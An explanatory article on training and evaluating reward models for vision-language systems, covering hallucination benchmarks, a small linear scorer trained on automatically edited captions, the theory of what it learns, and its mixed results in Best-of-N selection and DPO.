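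To make the test hard, Li, Wei and colleagues had four small models judge the candidate pairs for the hallucination and general parts, and kept only pairs that all four got wrong. People then removed pairs with doubtful labels. Selecting pairs by these models' errors explains some very low scores. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, is right on only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs, while guessing would get 50%. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Gemini models scored above 95%.

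*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs, and models wrote the rejected answer in a little over half of them. For captions and open requests, experts compared answers from two models drawn from a pool of six. For knowledge and mathematics, one model answered each question ten times, and each pair consists of a right attempt and a wrong one. Experts also read the reasoning behind the right attempts and discarded 40% of these pairs because that reasoning was flawed, which an outcome label can miss. Most of the other pairs have ready-made wrong answers, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

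The successor test, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve generated images. In the fourth, models such as GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about images. Some rejected answers in this task reach the right result through reasoning that all three annotators found seriously wrong, so a judge that compares only final results will fail on them. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 70.2% of the time on this task, and GPT-4o 51.9%.

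In all three tests, the judge gives one verdict on two whole answers and never has to locate the mistake, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, gets full credit. Step-level tests also exist. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists two, SVIP and VLRMBench.

### A scorer with 2,048 weights

The reward model in the October 2026 experiment is about as simple as one can be. The researchers took Qwen3-VL, froze it, and added a single layer of weights that turns its internal state into a score:

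$$s(x,y)=w^\top\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ of the answer in one chosen layer of the model. The formula averages these lists over the answer and multiplies the result by the weights $w$. For the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, $w$ has 2,048 trainable weights. A layer some way below the top worked best, and in the 4-billion-parameter version it scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. The researchers chose the layer by its results on Multimodal RewardBench, so the other two tests give less biased evidence.

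The chosen answers are detailed captions from a collection called PixMo, and a program makes the rejected ones by editing these captions. In one example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". In the set of 15,000 pairs used for most comparisons, 65% of the edits change words that describe colour, number, size or position. Another 17% replace the end of the caption with the end of another caption, 10% shuffle and drop sentences, and 8% substitute the caption of a different image. The program uses no language model and makes 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on a single processor core.

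Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on small batches of $B=8$ pairs, and compares every original in the batch with every edit:

$$L=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_i^+-s_j^-)\big).$$

The score of original $i$ is $s_i^+$, the score of edit $j$ is $s_j^-$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each original is compared once with its own edited copy and also with edits of seven other captions.

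### Why the score doesn't count errors

Suppose the scorer could give any caption any score. Let $P(a)$ be how often an item $a$ (an image, a prompt and a caption) occurs among the originals, and $Q(a)$ how often it occurs among the edits. Now take two items, $a$ and $b$. Training meets $a$ as the original and $b$ as the edit with frequency $P(a)Q(b)$, and the reverse with frequency $P(b)Q(a)$. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that $a$ wins equals the share of these meetings in which it does win:

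$$\sigma\big(\beta(s(a)-s(b))\big)=\frac{P(a)Q(b)}{P(a)Q(b)+P(b)Q(a)}.$$

Solving for the scores gives

$$s^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y|x)}{\bar q(y|x)}+C,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of original captions for an image and prompt, $\bar q$ is the distribution of edited ones, and $C$ is a constant. A caption gets a high score if it is much more common among originals than among edits. Nothing in the formula counts the errors in a caption or measures how bad they are.

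This makes no difference as long as the scorer only compares originals with edits. It matters when the scorer has to choose between two captions that a policy wrote. Suppose the edits only swap colours, and the policy describes the photograph of the brown dog in two ways:

- "A black dog is asleep on a sofa. A book lies next to it."
- "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa. A remote, a cup and a cat are next to it."

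The first caption, which has a wrong colour, looks like a typical edit. If it is 20 times as common among edits as among originals, its score is $10\times\log(1/20)\approx-30$, leaving out the constant. The second caption, which has three invented objects, is very rare among originals, and because the program never adds objects, it can be just as rare among edits. The ratio is then 1 and the score is 0, which is higher than the first caption's score.

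The real edits include some text from other images, so invented objects should lower the score somewhat. The formula also leaves out comparisons between an original and its own edit, which make up one eighth of the total and are the only ones that isolate a single error. It assumes that every caption could occur on both sides, which is false for captions of other images.

A second result describes the linear scorer more closely. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, of strength $\lambda$, the best weights satisfy

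$$w^*=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\,d\big],\qquad d=h^+-h^-.$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the averaged internal states of an original and an edit. The weights are an average of these differences, in which pairs that the scorer still gets wrong count for more. So the choice of edits determines what the scorer responds to. (The training algorithm the researchers used doesn't solve exactly this problem, so they measured the trained scorers instead of relying on the theory.)

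The theory also explains why edited captions make better negatives than captions of other images, which are even easier to obtain. Captions of other images teach a scorer to check whether the topic fits the image, but an inaccurate caption can fit the topic as well as an accurate one. An edit keeps the topic and changes a fact. In a simplified model, edits give the right ranking as long as more than half of the original captions are right. The experimental results are consistent with the theory. A model trained only on captions of other images got 99% of pairs with such negatives right, but its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was slightly below that of the untrained model.

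### Edits against RLAIF-V's pairs

The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter version on 15,000 edited pairs and on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, whose makers ranked models' own answers by counting false claims. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Training pairs | What training changes | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, without pairs shared with RLAIF-V |
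|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, word swaps only | Scorer only | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Edits, all kinds | Scorer only | 58.4 | 67.9 | Not reported |
| RLAIF-V | Scorer only | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Whole model | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

With the model frozen, edits beat RLAIF-V's pairs by 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and by 2 to 5 on VL-RewardBench. They also did better on hallucination, which RLAIF-V was built to reduce (76.9% to 78.1%, against 73.7%). When the whole model was trained, RLAIF-V's pairs did better than the edits on Multimodal RewardBench. For VL-RewardBench, the last column is the fair comparison, because about a quarter of that test overlaps with RLAIF-V's data. In that column, the edits still lead by two points, or about 18 pairs out of 921, which could be chance.

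The reversal suggests that edits did better in the first round because they are easy to learn. After training on edits, the scorer was right on 82% to 92% of new pairs of the same kind, but after training on RLAIF-V it was right on only 55% of new RLAIF-V pairs, so it had hardly learned them. A single layer of weights may not be able to pick out which of the many differences between two natural answers matter. Similarly, in *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used annotated pairs and raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5% by replacing a one-layer scorer with a suitable two-layer one.

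Two other things limit the comparison. The edited captions are longer, so the scorer got more than twice as much text from the same number of pairs. The table also has no row for training the whole model on edits under the same conditions, so it doesn't show whether edits would gain from that too.

In the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, the right reply to a question such as whether the person in a photo is rich or poor is "unclear". The 2-billion-parameter scorer got 99.8% of these pairs right and the 8-billion-parameter one got 18.7%, though both had trained on the same kind of edits. The smaller scorer tended to give higher scores to shorter answers and the larger one to longer answers, so the results have little to do with bias and the table leaves them out.

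The number of errors in each edited caption made almost no difference. Changing one word, three words or every suitable word (13.6 on average) gave results within 0.8 points of each other on both tests. But in APASI, replacing too many sentences made the trained policy worse. The reward model here was a frozen model with a small scorer, which is probably less able to learn the wrong thing.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. That is impressive for a method with no human preference labels, though GPT-4o is now an old model to compare against. If the three parts of the test count equally, the edit-trained scorer gets 64.9%. The edits are very cheap to make, but they don't produce the best reward model. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.8% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained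 on 321,000 pairs with separate verdicts for aspects such as counting and object location. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.2% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on 436,000 examples.

### Same accuracy, different scorers

To test whether the choice of edits matters, the researchers ranked edited pairs by how much the edit lowered the fit between caption and image, as measured by CLIP. They trained one scorer on the quarter with the largest drop and another on the quarter with the smallest. Their accuracy on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench was nearly the same, at 59.7% and 60.3% respectively. On VL-RewardBench, the scorer trained on the smallest drops did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% versus 72.0%) but worse on reasoning pairs (56.8% versus 63.4%).

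The gap on hallucination is 48 pairs out of 749, more than one would expect from chance in the choice of test pairs. The higher score apparently belongs to the scorer trained on edits CLIP could detect, since that scorer also did better on hallucination in the 4-billion-parameter version (76.5% against 72.1%).

The two sets of edits may differ in where the edit falls in the caption rather than in how obvious it is. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came after that cutoff, and the researchers took the "invisible" quarter from those pairs. Either way, the two sets produced different reward models, and a single accuracy figure did not show the difference.

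### Good at finding edits, poor at choosing captions

The next test used the scorers for Best-of-N selection. Qwen3-VL wrote 16 captions for each photograph, a scorer picked one, and CHAIR checked it for objects that weren't in the photograph. The scorers trained on edited captions did no better than greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at every step.

The failure occurred even though the scorers could detect errors. The researchers planted captions with a single deliberate error among the real ones, and every scorer ranked the correct source above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference in score was small compared with the usual differences between captions of the same photo, so it had little influence on which of the 16 captions scored highest.

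The scorers had learned something about whether a caption is true, whereas the reward models in Apple's study seem to have merely detected that someone had altered the text. When an edit kept the caption true, the smaller scorer scored the original higher 51% of the time and the larger one only 29% of the time. But both scorers judged truth best when the two captions were otherwise identical, which is almost never the case for captions sampled from a policy.

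### Training on the policy's own errors

If the optimum depends on the negatives, the obvious remedy is to use the mistakes that the scorer will have to catch. The researchers took the policy's own sampled answers and paired a right one with a wrong one for the same prompt. CHAIR decided which captions were right, and answer keys decided for questions. This gave 3,462 pairs, and the scorer trained on them made better choices. The table shows the percentage of selected captions that mention an absent object, for two sets of prompts and two sizes of policy:

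| How the caption is chosen | First set, 2B policy | First set, 8B policy | Second set, 2B policy | Second set, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 34.6 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Scorer trained on edits (8B) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Scorer trained on the policy's errors (2B) | 31.2 | 33.2 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Same, without pairs from the second set | – | – | 32.4 | 35.8 |
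| Best possible choice | 6.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 |

On average, the new scorer lowered the rate by 5.1 points compared with greedy decoding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). This was only about a sixth of the reduction that a perfect choice among the 16 captions would achieve.

The training pairs apparently came from the same caption pools the scorer later chose from, which would make the 5.1 points too optimistic. The fourth row is a cleaner test because the researchers left all pairs from the second set of prompts out of training. The gain on that set fell from 6.3 points to 4.1. The scorer had still trained on captions from the first set, so this tests new prompts rather than a new task.

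The new scorer was less accurate on VL-RewardBench, getting 61.5% compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the 2- and 8-billion-parameter scorers trained on edits. Even on the hallucination pairs, it got 68.8%, against 76.9% for the edit-trained scorer it replaced, although it was better at avoiding hallucination in the policy's captions.

The choice of training data may explain part of the fall. Only 1,038 of the 3,462 pairs were captions and the rest were question answering, so the scorer had little practice with the long descriptions common in the benchmark. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, however, the new scorer did slightly better than the old one (53.9% against 53.3%). In the 4-billion-parameter version, a scorer trained first on edits and then on 2,400 checked pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for edits alone. This result suggests that learning from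 the policy's errors doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though the paper gives no caption results for that scorer.

Two further experiments help to show what made the training pairs useful. In the first, the chosen answers were the policy's own captions and the rejected ones were edited copies. The scorer trained on these pairs did no better than random choice, so having the policy write the text isn't enough if the errors are still added by editing. In the second, people wrote the chosen captions and the policy wrote the rejected ones, with no check for errors. This scorer got only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, and the captions it selected contained more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. It had learned to tell human writing from machine writing. The useful pairs were those in which both answers came from the policy and a check had found an error in one of them.

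The main weakness of the result is that the researchers used CHAIR both to label the training captions and to grade the selected ones, so they trained the scorer on the same measure they used to test it. The paper also reports neither recall nor coverage, so the selected captions may just mention fewer objects overall. The researchers conclude only that the selected captions mention fewer absent objects, not that they are more accurate in general.

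### Random pairs did as well in DPO

The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter policy with DPO on three sets of its own answers. One set contained the checked pairs, another paired the answers that the 8-billion-parameter scorer trained on edits ranked highest and lowest, and the third paired two random answers to each prompt.

| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | Words per caption |
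|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |
| Checked for errors | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |
| Picked by the edit-trained scorer | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |

The share of captions with an error fell as much with random pairs as with checked ones. This is odd, because the upward and downward pushes from random labels should cancel on average and teach the policy nothing. The fall of 3.4 points is 17 captions out of 500, and is more likely due to chance than to learning. The equally small fall with checked pairs is therefore not convincing evidence of learning either.

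The checked pairs look better in the second column, where they lowered the share of absent objects by one point while random pairs hardly changed it. The scorer's picks gave the lowest share of captions with an error, but they also made the captions 7% shorter.

This was a weak test of DPO. The training program skipped 19% to 27% of the pairs because they were too long, and the loss barely fell. OPA-DPO, ViPSy and RLAIF-V achieved much larger reductions with a policy's own answers, so one small run isn't a reason to think that checking those answers is useless. In this experiment, though, the policy's own errors helped only with selection.

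### When accuracy predicts better selection

Li, Wei and colleagues had used six models as judges to pick the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench tended to produce larger improvements, with a correlation of 0.95 for one policy and 0.91 for another. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

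Both findings can be true. The six judges ranged from weak to very strong, and a benchmark that can separate judges that far apart may still be unable to rank scorers a few points apart. A strong judge can also often work out the answer to an exam question on its own, but captions have no single answer to work out.

In the October 2026 tests on questions, whether the scorers beat a majority vote also depended on how reliable the policy's most common answer was. On 500 hard questions about photographs, the 8-billion-parameter policy often repeated the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among its 16 answers was right only 66.8% of the time. The smaller edit-trained scorer picked a right answer 77.6% of the time and the larger one 74.0%, the reverse of their order on VL-RewardBench. But picking the answer with the highest log-probability, which needs no reward training, was right 76.0% of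 the time. On MathVista and MMMU, where the policy's most common answer was more reliable, the majority vote beat the scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

Yang, Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a different kind of experiment. They trained one version of Qwen3-VL-4B to score each answer separately and another to score all the candidates together:

| Test | Scores answers separately | Scores answers together |
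|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| Picking the best of four answers | 49.6 | 58.8 |

The version that was better on all three sets of image pairs was clearly worse at picking the best of four answers. That four-answer test has only 240 prompts, though, and its answers come from eight different models rather than one policy. With another base model, Molmo2-4B, scoring answers together was better on all four tests, so the mismatch doesn't occur with every base model.

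Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both answers came from the same model. In Best-of-N, all the answers come from the same model. Pair accuracy can therefore mislead when a benchmark mostly pairs answers by different models, because the task looks easier than it will be in use.

### Visual-ERM: edits and natural errors together

A developer can use both kinds of error. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined them in a reward model for turning pictures of charts, tables and vector graphics into code. A program runs the code to draw a new picture, and the reward model compares the new picture with the original.

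The method gets its errors from two sources. Strong models edit correct code to add errors from a fixed list, and weaker models attempt the task themselves. Liu, Ding and colleagues wanted the edits to cover every type of error and the attempts to supply mistakes that a policy actually makes. However, the attempts come from other models, so their errors are natural but not necessarily those of the policy in training. GPT-5 mini labelled each difference between the two pictures with its type, location, severity and a description.

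For reinforcement learning, the severities are added up into one number per answer:

$$r=r_{\text{render}}+\operatorname{clip}\!\left(1-\frac{S}{S_{\max}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

$S$ is the total severity of the errors in an answer, $S_{\max}$ is the highest total in the batch for that task, and $r_{\text{render}}$ is 1 if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't identify which part of the chart was wrong, but training with it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score from 69.6 to 78.0 on charts and from 76.8 to 79.5 on tables. A reward based on overall image similarity did nearly as well on charts (76.1) but badly on tables (65.3), where one wrong digit hardly changes the image.

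The locations and descriptions are more useful when the policy receives them as input. With three rounds of feedback from Visual-ERM and no further training, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on charts rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as large a gain as reinforcement learning produced. When Qwen3-VL-8B generated its own feedback instead, the score fell to 65.7.

Liu, Ding and colleagues also built a test of whether a model can identify where the errors are. Each of its 1,335 items pairs an original picture with a flawed copy, and the model has to list the differences. On the strict measure, Visual-ERM reached an F1 score of 42.1, compared with 5.3 for the same model before training and 29.5 for the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

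None of this shows how much the edits and the natural errors each contributed. Liu, Ding and colleagues list ablations of the task mix, the reward formula and the number of feedback rounds, but not of the mix of error sources. A run on each source alone, with the same number of examples, would answer the question.

The closest thing to such a test comes from reward models that score generated images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes adding constructed pairs, in which the image stays the same and the prompt changes, to ordinary human preferences between two images. The mixture improved both the prediction of human preferences and the understanding of what the images show. Using the resulting reward model for Best-of-N selection also raised scores on difficult prompts by an average of 4.0%. However, the constructed pairs supplemented human judgments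 of real outputs and did not replace them.
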